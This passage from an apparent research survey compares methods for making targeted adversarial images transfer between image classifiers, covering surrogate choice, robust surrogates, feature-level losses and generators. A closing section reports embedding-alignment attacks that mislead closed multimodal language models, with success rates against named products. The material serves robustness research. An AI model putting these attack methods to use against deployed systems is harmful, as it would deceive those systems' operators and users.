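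An even closer pair gives a similar result. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, attacked a ResNet-50 with the Logit loss and tested the images on ResNet50V2, a revision of the same design that reorders the operations inside each block. The success rate was 15.3%, compared with 77.9% on DenseNet-121.

No single architecture is a good surrogate for every purpose. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) cites an earlier finding that adversarial images built on VGG networks transferred well to all victim networks, while those built on other networks almost never transferred to a different architecture family. In the paper's own tests on commercial image-recognition services, no architecture was best overall. In the targeted attacks of Zhao and colleagues, VGG-16 was one of the two weakest surrogates.

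All this evidence is correlational. Published networks with different architectures usually also differ in training schedule, image preprocessing and data augmentation, and any of these could affect which features they learn.

### Does the spread of the logits explain them?

Weng and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that networks with similar logit distributions probably share more of their decision boundaries. They inferred this from plots of the logits' standard deviation and the gap between the highest logit and the mean, for 1,000 images on several networks. The gap varied greatly from image to image but in much the same way on every network, while the standard deviation differed between networks. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 had similar distributions, and attacks also transferred well between them.

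The standard deviation of the logits cannot itself determine whether an attack transfers. Doubling all of a victim's logits doubles their standard deviation but changes none of its labels. If a surrogate's logits are all doubled, the gradient of the Logit loss doubles too, but the sign step discards this change in scale. Attacks could therefore transfer perfectly between networks with very different standard deviations, or not at all between networks with identical ones. At most, similar standard deviations are a sign that two networks are similar in some other way.

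The experiments also give the idea little support. Images transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at 81.3% and in the other direction at 55.7%, although the similarity between the two distributions is the same both ways. Weng and colleagues designed normalised calibration, which changes the surrogate's logits, partly to reduce the differences between networks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where transfer was worst, it raised average success across the sixteen networks only from 9.2% to 9.4%.

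### The same architecture with different weights

If architecture were the main obstacle, changing a surrogate's weights while keeping its architecture should help little. Wu and colleagues made this change in three steps:

1. They copied the surrogate and trained the copy further on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights where the training loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly.
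2. They trained the surrogate to reproduce the copy's output probabilities, again penalising sharpness.
3. They multiplied the weights of the convolutional layers by 0.93. This approximates the average of many networks that have each lost a random 7% of those weights.

They compared the result with two earlier methods. LGV trains the surrogate for ten more epochs, saves 40 sets of weights along the way and attacks them in turn. RAP does not change the surrogate and looks for an image whose loss stays low when its pixel values change slightly. All the attacks in the table ran for 100 iterations with the Logit loss.

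| Surrogate | Victim | Original weights | RAP | LGV | Retrained and rescaled |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 2.1% | 3.5% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 7.8% | 14.4% | 54.5% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 64.3% | 56.2% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 9.8% | 9.9% | – | 41.9% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 12.2% | 9.8% | – | 51.7% |

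(The default settings of LGV do not work with VGG-16.)

With new weights, Inception-v3 became a better surrogate for ResNet-50 than an ordinary DenseNet-121, which reached 39.3% in the same experiment. The architecture, victim and objective were unchanged, so most of the original failure must come from what Inception-v3 had learned. The result also shows that a surrogate does not need skip connections, since neither Inception-v3 nor VGG-16 has them.

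The LGV result shows that an attack can succeed on the surrogate and still fail to transfer. Images built directly on the original Inception-v3 succeeded 99.0% of the time on that network but only 1.9% of the time on VGG-16, because the ordinary attack had found patterns that suited one set of weights. Images built on LGV's 40 versions of Inception-v3 succeeded only 55.0% of the time on the original and 49.5% of the time on VGG-16.

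Small changes to a network's weights can greatly affect how well attacks made on it transfer. Transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 was 7.7% with the original weights, 35.0% with rescaling alone, 46.5% with retraining alone and 70.3% with both. Rescaling involves no training and changes each layer by only 7%, but its effect builds up over dozens of layers and can change the final features considerably.

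Architecture still matters after retraining and rescaling. In the test with six surrogates, the retrained and rescaled networks raised success on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP from 16.3% to 58.7%. Success also rose on the two ViT versions, but only to 24.2% and 34.7%.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also held the architecture constant. It found that surrogates taken from an earlier stage of training transferred better than fully trained ones. It concluded that a surrogate with the victim's own architecture and training procedure is not the worst case for the victim, contrary to what people had assumed.

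*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) examined the random choice of weights in training the surrogate. For targeted attacks, two surrogates gave the same outcome in 82% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the transfer rate, because two surrogates that each succeeded on a random 10% of cases would agree 82% of the time by chance.

### Surrogates trained to resist small perturbations

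Adversarial training attacks a network's training images and teaches it to classify the altered versions correctly. Springer and colleagues used published ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different limits on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The most useful limit was 0.1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 255.

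They took 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, one from each class, and gave each a different random target. They then ran Zhao and colleagues' attack with the Logit loss, at the usual limit of 16. The table gives targeted transfer rates for three of the training limits.

| Victim | No adversarial training | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
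| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (ViT version) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks made on a slightly robust surrogate transferred better to every victim than attacks made on an ordinary one, and the gain was greatest where the ordinary surrogate's attacks had transferred poorly. Convolutional victims were easiest to attack from a surrogate trained with a perturbation limit near 0.1, while transformers were easiest to attack from somewhat more robust surrogates.

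The surrogate also mattered more than the objective. Plain cross-entropy on the surrogate trained with a limit of 0.1 beat the Logit loss on the ordinary ResNet-50 for all ten victims that Springer and colleagues list. When both losses used the surrogate trained with a limit of 1, cross-entropy still beat the Logit loss for seven of the eight convolutional victims, though not for ViT or CLIP. The advantage of the Logit loss thus depends partly on using an ordinary network as the surrogate.

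The starting rates in this experiment are unusually high. The rate from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 is 43.6%, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 9.4%. The two groups used different images and network weights, and Springer and colleagues describe their input transformation as a random affine one, which may be stronger than resizing and padding.

Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison in their own set-up, using a ResNet-50 trained with the same limit of 0.1. Success rose from 0.7% to 10.8% on ViT, from 13.1% to 49.5% on LeViT and from 30.7% to 62.4% on Inception-v3, but fell from 65.4% to 59.7% on VGG-16. Averaged over the sixteen networks, using the robust surrogate with the Logit loss raised success by 21 percentage points, while adding normalised calibration to the ordinary surrogate raised it by 3.

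### Fragile features and shared features

Springer and colleagues explain these results through non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network classify images but that a tiny perturbation can switch on or off. The idea originally explained why attacks transfer at all, since networks trained on the same data can learn the same fragile patterns, whatever their architecture. Springer and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks share too few of these patterns for targeted attacks to transfer reliably. For example, an attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 can reach the target through fragile patterns that ViT does not use.

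On this account, a little adversarial training removes the most fragile features and leaves those that many other networks also use. Too much makes the surrogate insensitive to features that ordinary victims still use, so the attack no longer alters them. Transfer should therefore rise and then fall as the surrogate's robustness increases, and it did. More robust surrogates should also work better against victims that are themselves very robust. When the victims had been trained with a limit of 3, success did keep growing well beyond the level of surrogate robustness that worked best against ordinary convolutional networks.

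Springer and colleagues then tested the features without using class labels. They paired each of 990 starting images with each of 10 target images, giving 9,900 pairs, and perturbed the starting image in each pair until its features on the surrogate resembled the target's. They fed both images to another network and measured the cosine between their feature vectors.

| Victim | No adversarial training | Limit 0.1 | Limit 5 |
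|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.584 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 0.539 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.321 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| LeViT | 0.051 | 0.165 | 0.070 |

Matching an image to a target on an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly made it resemble that target on ViT. A slightly robust surrogate did better on every victim, but a very robust one lost most of the gain. ResNet50V2 also scored far below DenseNet-121, as it had when the attack aimed at a class.

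These cosines are safest to compare within a row. With the ordinary surrogate, CLIP's cosine was 0.529, but CLIP gave the target label to only 0.4% of images, perhaps because its feature vectors point in roughly similar directions. The test uses a transfer attack to measure shared features, so it is not independent evidence of why attacks transfer, but it does show that more than the final label carries over.

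Awad and colleagues tested robust surrogates on a larger scale, but they used only untargeted attacks and did not use the Logit loss. They trained 36 architectures adversarially, then chose four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, using an ordinary and a robust version of each. Their attack combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

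| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Robust surrogates were stronger against both groups, by 6 points for ordinary victims and 35 for robust ones. The advantage held in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers. The robust victims classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack accounts for only part of their low accuracy. This affects comparisons between the two columns but not within them.

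The small gain against ordinary victims fits the earlier finding that a surrogate can be too robust. Awad and colleagues trained with a limit of 2 on every colour value, which allows a Euclidean length of about 3 in a 224 by 224 image, far more than the 0.1 that worked best for Springer and colleagues. The two kinds of limit are not strictly comparable, however.

To explain transfer, Awad and colleagues used attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's answer. On a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They conclude that robust networks share meaningful features and that attacks on those features therefore transfer. The maps are consistent with this but show only a correlation. One could test for causation by suppressing the shared features on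 the surrogate and checking whether transfer falls.

Attacks transfer better from robust surrogates because of how those networks were trained, since the experiments changed the training while keeping the architecture fixed. It is less certain why the training helps. Adversarial training alters a network's features, but it also makes the output change more smoothly as the pixels change, and that smoothness alone could help transfer.

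### Flat and sharp optima

The loss is low for images on which the attack succeeds. The victim's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, so an image in a narrow minimum on the surrogate may have a high loss on the victim. An image in a broad minimum is more likely to keep a low loss.

RAP applies this idea to the pixels. At each iteration, it finds the small extra perturbation that raises the loss most, then updates the image to lower the loss at that worst point. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, RAP raised the success rate only from 2.1% to 3.5% for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, and lowered it by 8 percentage points for those transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. They ran RAP for 100 iterations, which may be too few. Zheng and colleagues, whose group developed RAP, ran it for 400.

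Sharpness-aware training applies the same idea to the weights and was far more effective. Wu and colleagues plotted the loss around each version of ResNet-50 and found it became flatter as they applied their steps. But other things changed too. LGV came close to their results just by training further and using many sets of weights, and the rescaling step helped without any training for flatness.

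Zheng and colleagues gave the idea a theoretical basis by proving an upper limit on how badly an image can do on unseen networks. Let R_V be its average loss over the population of victims, and R_S its average loss on K sampled surrogates. In slightly simplified notation, with high probability,

R_V(x) ≤ max_{‖e‖≤ρ} R_S(x + e) + D/c₁ + c₂r + C_K

The first term is the highest loss within a distance ρ of the image. It is low only if the attack succeeds on the surrogates and the loss surface around the image is flat. D measures how differently surrogates and victims respond to adversarial images, counting only images whose surrogate loss is at most r. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the trade-off between the two terms. C_K accounts for having only K surrogates and shrinks as K grows. The targeted version uses the loss for the target class.

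A large D makes the theorem's guarantee weak. In the simplest version of the theorem, losses lie between 0 and 1, c₁ is at most 1, and D is the largest gap between average victim loss and average surrogate loss over all images that succeed on the surrogates. If even one such image has a loss of 0 on the surrogates and 0.9 on the victims, D is at least 0.9, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing for any image, however flat the loss is around it. Attacks from ResNet-50 on ViT often produce such images. The attacker also cannot calculate D without the victims. Since the theorem gives only an upper limit, it does not prove that an image in a sharp minimum must fail.

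Its practical advice is to choose surrogates that differ from one another and look for an image around which the loss is flat on all of them. Zheng and colleagues did this with their DRAP attack, starting from five networks: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt, a ViT, and robust versions of a ResNet-50 and of a transformer called XCiT. They trained each for another 40 epochs and saved it after every epoch, which gave 200 surrogates. The attack takes one step on each surrogate and, after a short start-up phase, finds a separate worst-case perturbation for each.

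The table gives the average targeted success rate on 31 victim models at a perturbation limit of 16. SIA transforms different parts of the image in different ways, and AdaEA adjusts how much each surrogate contributes.

| Victims | I-FGSM | RAP | SIA | AdaEA | DRAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional | 5.4% | 14.5% | 62.0% | 34.6% | 77.6% |
| Transformers and related designs | 0.5% | 3.1% | 41.5% | 18.9% | 56.4% |
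| Robust convolutional | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Robust transformers | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 11.4% |

DRAP did best or tied for best in every group, but the comparison is uneven because it used 195 extra surrogates, while the other methods used only the five original networks. On robust victims, AdaEA almost exactly matched DRAP without those extra surrogates or a search for flat regions.

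Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of flatness directly by removing it from DRAP, though only in untargeted attacks at a limit of 4. Average success fell from 46.1% to 43.6%. It fell from 42.6% to 36.3% on ordinary transformers and related designs, and by less than a percentage point on the robust groups. Flatness in the pixels therefore has a modest effect once the surrogates are varied, but its effect on targeted attacks remains unmeasured.

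The interventions on weights have much larger effects, but each changes several properties of the surrogate at once. Slight adversarial training, sharpness-aware training and rescaling might all work by removing features peculiar to one network, by smoothing the loss, or both. Measuring flatness and shared features on the same set of altered surrogates would show which better predicts transfer. Separating them as causes would require surrogates that are equally smooth but rely on different features.

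## Objectives on internal features and image embeddings

An attacker can compute the objective from an inner layer of the surrogate, without retraining it, in the hope that many networks share the features found there. Feature-level objectives easily beat short cross-entropy attacks but have no clear advantage over the better output-level objectives.

### Classifiers on inner layers

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, introduced the feature distribution attack (FDA). An inner layer has no output for a class such as "church", so the attacker trains one:

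1. The attacker freezes the surrogate, chooses a layer l and records that layer's activations f_l(x) for the ImageNet training images.
2. A small network with two hidden layers of 200 units learns to estimate, from these activations, the probability that an image belongs to the target class.
3. The attack changes the pixels to raise this probability. The surrogate's layers above l play no part.

The best version also rewards moving the activations away from their original values. It maximises

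p(t | f_l(x + δ)) + η ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

with η set to only 0.000001. This tiny term nevertheless raised transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 12.6% to 24.3%. A possible reason is that the attack computes the first term as a cross-entropy, whose gradient fades as the small network's probability approaches 1. The second term could then determine the direction of the step. Inkawhich and colleagues did not test this.

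They tried layers at many depths and found that attacks on middle layers transferred best. The best layer of a surrogate was the same for every victim, so an attacker can find it by testing the surrogate's layers against a second network of their own. They suggest that earlier layers do not yet represent classes, while later layers process them in ways specific to one network.

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), the same group combined several layers in the objective and added cross-entropy at the output. The original attack did not reliably reach the target even on the surrogate, because the class probabilities at the best inner layer correlated only weakly with those at the output. The table gives targeted transfer rates after 10 iterations.

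| Objective | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output only, with momentum | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| One inner layer | 19.4% | 13.6% | 20.4% |
| One inner layer and cross-entropy | 40.3% | 24.9% | 37.4% |
| Five inner layers | 38.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% |
| Five inner layers and cross-entropy | 57.9% | 43.5% | 50.1% |

Adding cross-entropy on the output to an objective that used a single inner layer doubled transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, about as much as adding four more layers did. The output therefore supplied useful information that the inner layer lacked.

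The output-only attack was a weak baseline because it had no random resizing and stopped after 10 iterations. Zhao and colleagues included FDA only in their test without a perturbation limit, because its code was not available. With four inner layers and cross-entropy, FDA reached 65.8% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 48.1% to VGG-16, below plain cross-entropy and well below the Logit loss. The plain cross-entropy and Logit attacks used random resizing, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

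FDA also takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate classifier for every class at every chosen layer, which would mean 5,000 classifiers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at five layers. FDA has a clearer advantage when the surrogate and victim have learned different sets of classes from different data. In some tests of this setting, Inkawhich and colleagues achieved ten times the targeted success of other transfer attacks.

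### A generator that imitates the target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained a generator instead of optimising each image separately. Their method, TTP, needs a new generator for each combination of target class and surrogate, but a trained generator alters any image in a single pass. Training uses 50,000 photographs of any kind, 1,300 photographs of the target class and a frozen surrogate:

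1. The generator alters a batch of photographs, along with randomly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of them.
2. A fixed blur removes fine detail from the results, and clipping keeps each one within the perturbation limit.
3. The surrogate processes the altered images and a batch of real photographs of the target class.
4. The loss measures how much the surrogate's outputs differ between the two groups, and its gradient updates the generator's weights.

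Let p be the surrogate's softmax probabilities for an altered image and q those for a real photograph of the target class. The main part of the loss is

D(p‖q) + D(q‖p), where D(q‖p) = Σ_j q_j log(q_j / p_j)

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in both directions, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. A second part applies the same formula to the altered copies. A third compares similarity patterns within a batch, so that the altered images resemble their altered copies the way real target photographs resemble one another.

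When the surrogate is an ImageNet classifier, TTP is an output-level objective, because the "features" it matches are the classifier's 1,000 class outputs. Naseer and colleagues present it as a way to match features without relying on class boundaries. If the surrogate gives a real photograph a target probability of 1, D(q‖p) reduces to −log p_t, which is ordinary cross-entropy. TTP differs from cross-entropy because the surrogate also assigns real photographs small probabilities for other classes, which TTP reproduces. The gradient of D(q‖p) with respect to logit z_i is p_i − q_i, which is zero once the altered images have the same probabilities as real ones.

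TTP works on features in the strict sense when the surrogate has no class outputs. Naseer and colleagues trained generators using MoCo, a network that learns from unlabelled images, as the surrogate. These generators transferred better than GAP and CDA, two earlier kinds trained with a classifier that had learned from labelled images. Targeted attacks can therefore transfer without a surrogate trained on class labels, if the attacker has photographs of the target.

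### TTP against output-level losses

Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with the Logit loss on ten target classes, using either ResNet-50 alone or a group of four ResNets as surrogates.

| Limit | Attack | One surrogate, DenseNet-121 | One surrogate, VGG-16 | Four surrogates, DenseNet-121 | Four surrogates, VGG-16 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Logit loss | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
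| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit loss | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP performed better only with a single surrogate and the larger perturbation limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on many photographs lets TTP learn good features of the target class from one network, so it gains less from additional surrogates. TTP also produces clearer patterns of the target class, which may require larger perturbations than a limit of 8 allows.

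This comparison changes both the loss and whether a trained generator is used. Weng and colleagues trained generators that differed from TTP's set-up only in the loss, which isolates its effect. The table shows attack success on four victim models with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It includes results for GAP, which also used cross-entropy.

| Training loss | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | Wide ResNet-50 |
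|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GAP | 58.5% | 71.7% | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| Cross-entropy in TTP's set-up | 70.4% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| TTP | 78.2% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| Cross-entropy at T = 5 | 86.7% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 93.2% |

Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 5 before computing cross-entropy beat distribution matching (TTP) on every victim model. The average including the surrogate was 92.0% for T = 5 and 83.1% for TTP. The temperature-based generator needed no photographs of the target class. When both generators were trained on paintings instead of photographs, the averages including the surrogate were 89.7% for T = 5 and 81.3% for TTP.

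The first two rows suggest that much of TTP's lead over GAP came from how its generator was trained. With plain cross-entropy, TTP's set-up raised average success on the victim models by about 12 points, while replacing cross-entropy with TTP's losses added less than 4. The rows come from different groups' experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the lead of T = 5 over TTP is large. Since TTP's loss on ResNet-50 uses only class outputs, these results don't show whether feature-level objectives are better than output-level ones.

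### Fine-tuning a finished image

Feature-level and output-level objectives can also work in sequence. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, start with a finished adversarial image and adjust it for a few more iterations at a middle layer. Their method, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), needs no extra training data:

1. It hides random patches of the adversarial image and computes how strongly each activation at the chosen layer raises the target logit. It averages these gradients over many masked copies and smooths the result, which gives a set of weights A_t.
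2. It computes similar weights A_o for the original class, using the original image.
3. It changes the pixels to increase Σ (A_t − 0.2A_o)·f_l(x), where the sum covers all activations at the layer.
4. After a short warm-up, it averages the images from successive iterations, giving later ones more weight.

The weights A_t come from the target logit, so this feature-level objective still depends on the output. For small changes, Σ A_t·f_l(x) is a smoothed linear approximation of the target logit. Because the weights stay fixed, the attack cannot keep exploiting how the surrogate's later layers respond to each new change.

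The table gives targeted transfer rates before and after fine-tuning. Weng and colleagues proposed the calibrated loss, and the suppression method lowers the scores of the original class and other high-scoring classes.

| Starting loss | DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 11.3% → 50.3% | 44.9% → 66.3% | 0.3% → 5.9% |
| Logit loss | 37.1% → 53.2% | 70.0% → 78.6% | 10.2% → 16.9% |
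| Calibrated loss | 33.5% → 56.6% | 71.0% → 78.3% | 7.5% → 17.6% |
| Suppression | 40.5% → 61.6% | 74.3% → 79.5% | 11.2% → 18.5% |

From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, fine-tuning added 39 points for cross-entropy and 16 for the Logit loss, which reduced the gap between them from 26 points to 3. Fine-tuning can therefore make up for much of a poor starting loss, but it did not do so for every model pair. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, the Logit loss remained 11 points ahead of cross-entropy. Suppression gave the best final result on all three pairs.

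Moving to an inner layer explains only part of the improvement. An earlier method, FFT, fine-tunes at the same layer but keeps only the last image and hides individual pixels instead of patches. On transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, FFT raised the success rate of the cross-entropy attack to 34.8%, while AaF raised it to 50.3%. Starting from the Logit loss, FFT reached 49.3% and AaF reached 53.2%.

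Fine-tuning also added less when the surrogate was a slightly robust ResNet-50. Under the Logit loss, it raised transfer to DenseNet-121 only from 78.6% to 79.3%, but transfer to Inception-v3 from 26.1% to 34.2%. The robust surrogate may have removed some of the network-specific patterns that fine-tuning would otherwise correct.

Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with TTP, using ten targets and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. At a limit of 16, the Logit loss with fine-tuning nearly matched TTP on DenseNet-121 (78.8% against 79.5%) but fell well behind on Inception-v3 (23.2% against 39.8%). At a limit of 8, it beat TTP on DenseNet-121 (44.8% against 38.6%).

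### Newer generators

An experiment by Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) seems to favour features much more strongly. In *AIM*, they trained a generator that receives the image to be altered and a photograph of the target class, called the guide. One loss compares the surrogate's logits for the altered image and the guide. Another pulls the altered image's middle-layer features toward the guide's and away from the original image's. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, average success over ten networks, including the surrogate, was 16.5% with the logit-level loss, 42.1% with the feature-level loss and 61.5% with both.

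The logit-level loss in this comparison is an unusual one:

½‖z(x′) − z(g)‖² + ½ max(0, 0.2 − ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖)²

where x′ is the altered image, x the original, g the guide and z the vector of all 1,000 logits. The second term is zero unless the altered image's logits are almost identical to the original's. The first asks the generator to reproduce every logit of the guide, including those of classes that have nothing to do with the target. If ResNet-152's logits are spread like ResNet-50's and vary independently between images, about 95% of the initial squared error comes from classes other than the target and the original. The result shows that copying a photograph's logits is a poor objective. It says little about the Logit loss or cross-entropy at a suitable temperature, which Li and colleagues did not test.

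Plain cross-entropy can work very well for training a generator. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, TGAF. It uses a text-to-image diffusion model to turn the name of the target class into a two-dimensional pattern, which guides the generator. During training, TGAF also blanks out two random blocks of the perturbation, so that the rest must be enough to produce the target label.

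With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TGAF reached 78.3% on DenseNet-121 and 33.0% on ViT-B. The Logit loss, optimised separately for each image, reached 3.0% and 0.6%. CGNC, an earlier multi-target generator, reached 62.9% and 24.8%. Inception-v3 had been one of the weakest surrogates for image-by-image attacks, yet an output-level loss produced highly transferable patterns on it once a generator had to learn them from many images. The TGAF paper does not compare losses, so a temperature or a feature-level term might improve the method further.

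### Attacking models that have no class logits

Attackers have fewer objectives to choose from against multimodal large language models, which answer questions about images in text. These models have no fixed list of image classes, and operators of closed models do not reveal the models' weights, gradients or internal features. An attacker can still choose a target image and try to make the model describe the altered image as if it were the target.

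Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, do this with open image encoders as surrogates. An encoder such as CLIP converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The basic loss is

L = 1 − cos(e(x′), e(y))

where e(x′) is the embedding of the altered image and e(y) that of the target image. This has the same form as the angle objective for classifiers, with the target image's embedding in place of the target class's weight vector.

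The activation attack of 2019 already copied a single target image, matching its features at one layer of an ImageNet classifier. Naseer and colleagues report that it succeeded only 2.0% of the time when transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The newer attacks use several large encoders and hundreds of iterations, and they count a similar description as a success instead of requiring an exact label.

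A single embedding summarises the whole image and can miss local detail. Jia and colleagues therefore also match parts of the two images in their attack, IAU-FOA:

1. They make five copies of the altered image at different brightness levels, with random changes to the colour balance.
2. Each of five surrogate encoders produces one embedding for the whole image and one for each small patch. Three of the encoders are versions of CLIP.
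3. A clustering algorithm groups the patch embeddings of each image into ten clusters.
4. Optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections at the lowest total cost, matches the altered image's clusters with the target's. The cost of a pair is 1 minus the cosine between the cluster centres. Clusters without a good match have less influence.
5. The loss adds the whole-image term to twice the local term. Encoders whose similarity to the target has recently risen most receive more weight.

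The attack runs for 300 iterations at the usual limit of 16. An earlier version, FOA-Attack, combined whole-image and cluster matching but required a match for every cluster. Among the other predecessors, AnyAttack is trained on unlabelled images, AdvDiffVLM generates adversarial images with a diffusion model, M-Attack and its second version focus on details of the target, and MPCAttack combines features from different kinds of encoders.

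Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of source and target images. Each model described both the altered image and the target image in at most 25 words, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of six closed models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AnyAttack | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
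| AdvDiffVLM | 11.6% | 5.5% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| M-Attack | 28.5% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 34.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 34.0% | 58.1% | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | 45.3% | 67.3% | 72.4% | 58.9% |
| IAU-FOA | 69.6% | 77.6% | 82.2% | 75.0% |

All the attacks except AdvDiffVLM used the same surrogates, perturbation limit and number of iterations. On five newer closed models tested in August 2026, IAU-FOA had an average success rate of 66.7% and MPCAttack 45.2%. These success rates are not comparable with targeted transfer rates on ImageNet, where the victim model must output one exact label out of 1,000. The comparison also includes no logit-based attack, so it shows that embedding alignment is effective where class logits are missing, but not that it is better where they are available.

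Jia and colleagues support the local matching with a proof that one step guided by optimal transport improves alignment on the victim more than a step that matches all clusters equally. The proof assumes that making corresponding clusters more similar on the surrogate helps on the victim more than making unrelated clusters more similar. This assumption is much of what a theory of transfer would need to explain.

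Their experiments show that the objective accounts for only part of the improvement. On 100 image pairs, the full attack averaged 85.5% success across the six models. These pairs were easier than the full set, since M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also did about 10 points better on them. Success fell to 69.2% without the local matching, 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, 80.0% when all encoders had equal weight, and 81.2% when every cluster had to be matched.

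## How losses are compared and how much they contribute

A published success rate measures the whole attack, including the loss, the input transformations, the momentum, the number of iterations and the choice of surrogate. Some of the other components affect the success rate more than the loss does, and some change which loss performs best.

### Groups of surrogates

Zhao and colleagues' test on similar networks, which reversed Po+Trip's early lead, used three Inception-type networks (Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2) and three ResNets. They built each image on five of the six and tested it on the sixth, so the surrogates always included networks similar to the victim. The table gives average targeted transfer rates.

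| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Po+Trip | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit loss | 57.8% | 88.1% |

When several related networks served as surrogates, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy on all six victim models after 20 iterations but lost on all six after 100. Over the same span, the Logit loss's lead over cross-entropy shrank from 6.2 points to 0.4. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, that lead was 24 points after 100 iterations. Zhao and colleagues consider the multi-surrogate test too easy to show how strong each loss is. Attacking several related networks at once may also prevent much of the overfitting that cross-entropy suffers on a single surrogate.

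They therefore designed a harder test, in which no surrogate has an architecture similar to the victim's. One of the four usual networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3) is the victim, and the attack weights the other three equally. The Logit loss clearly beat both other losses, and both it and cross-entropy transferred much better than they had from a single surrogate. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test, T = 5 and the gap did better than the Logit loss, which was well ahead of cross-entropy, and Po+Trip was weakest. Both groups published these results only as plots.

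The four victims differ in difficulty in this test. When DenseNet-121 is the victim, the surrogates include ResNet-50, which transfers well to it even alone. No single surrogate in the group transfers well to Inception-v3. An average over the four can hide the fact that a loss helps only on the easy victims.

### Easy and hard target classes

The target's rank in the surrogate's predictions for the unaltered image also affects the comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested six ranks, from the runner-up to the least likely of the 1,000 classes. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. Zhao and colleagues do not name their networks, but they probably used the same pair, because the Logit results in the two studies agree so closely.

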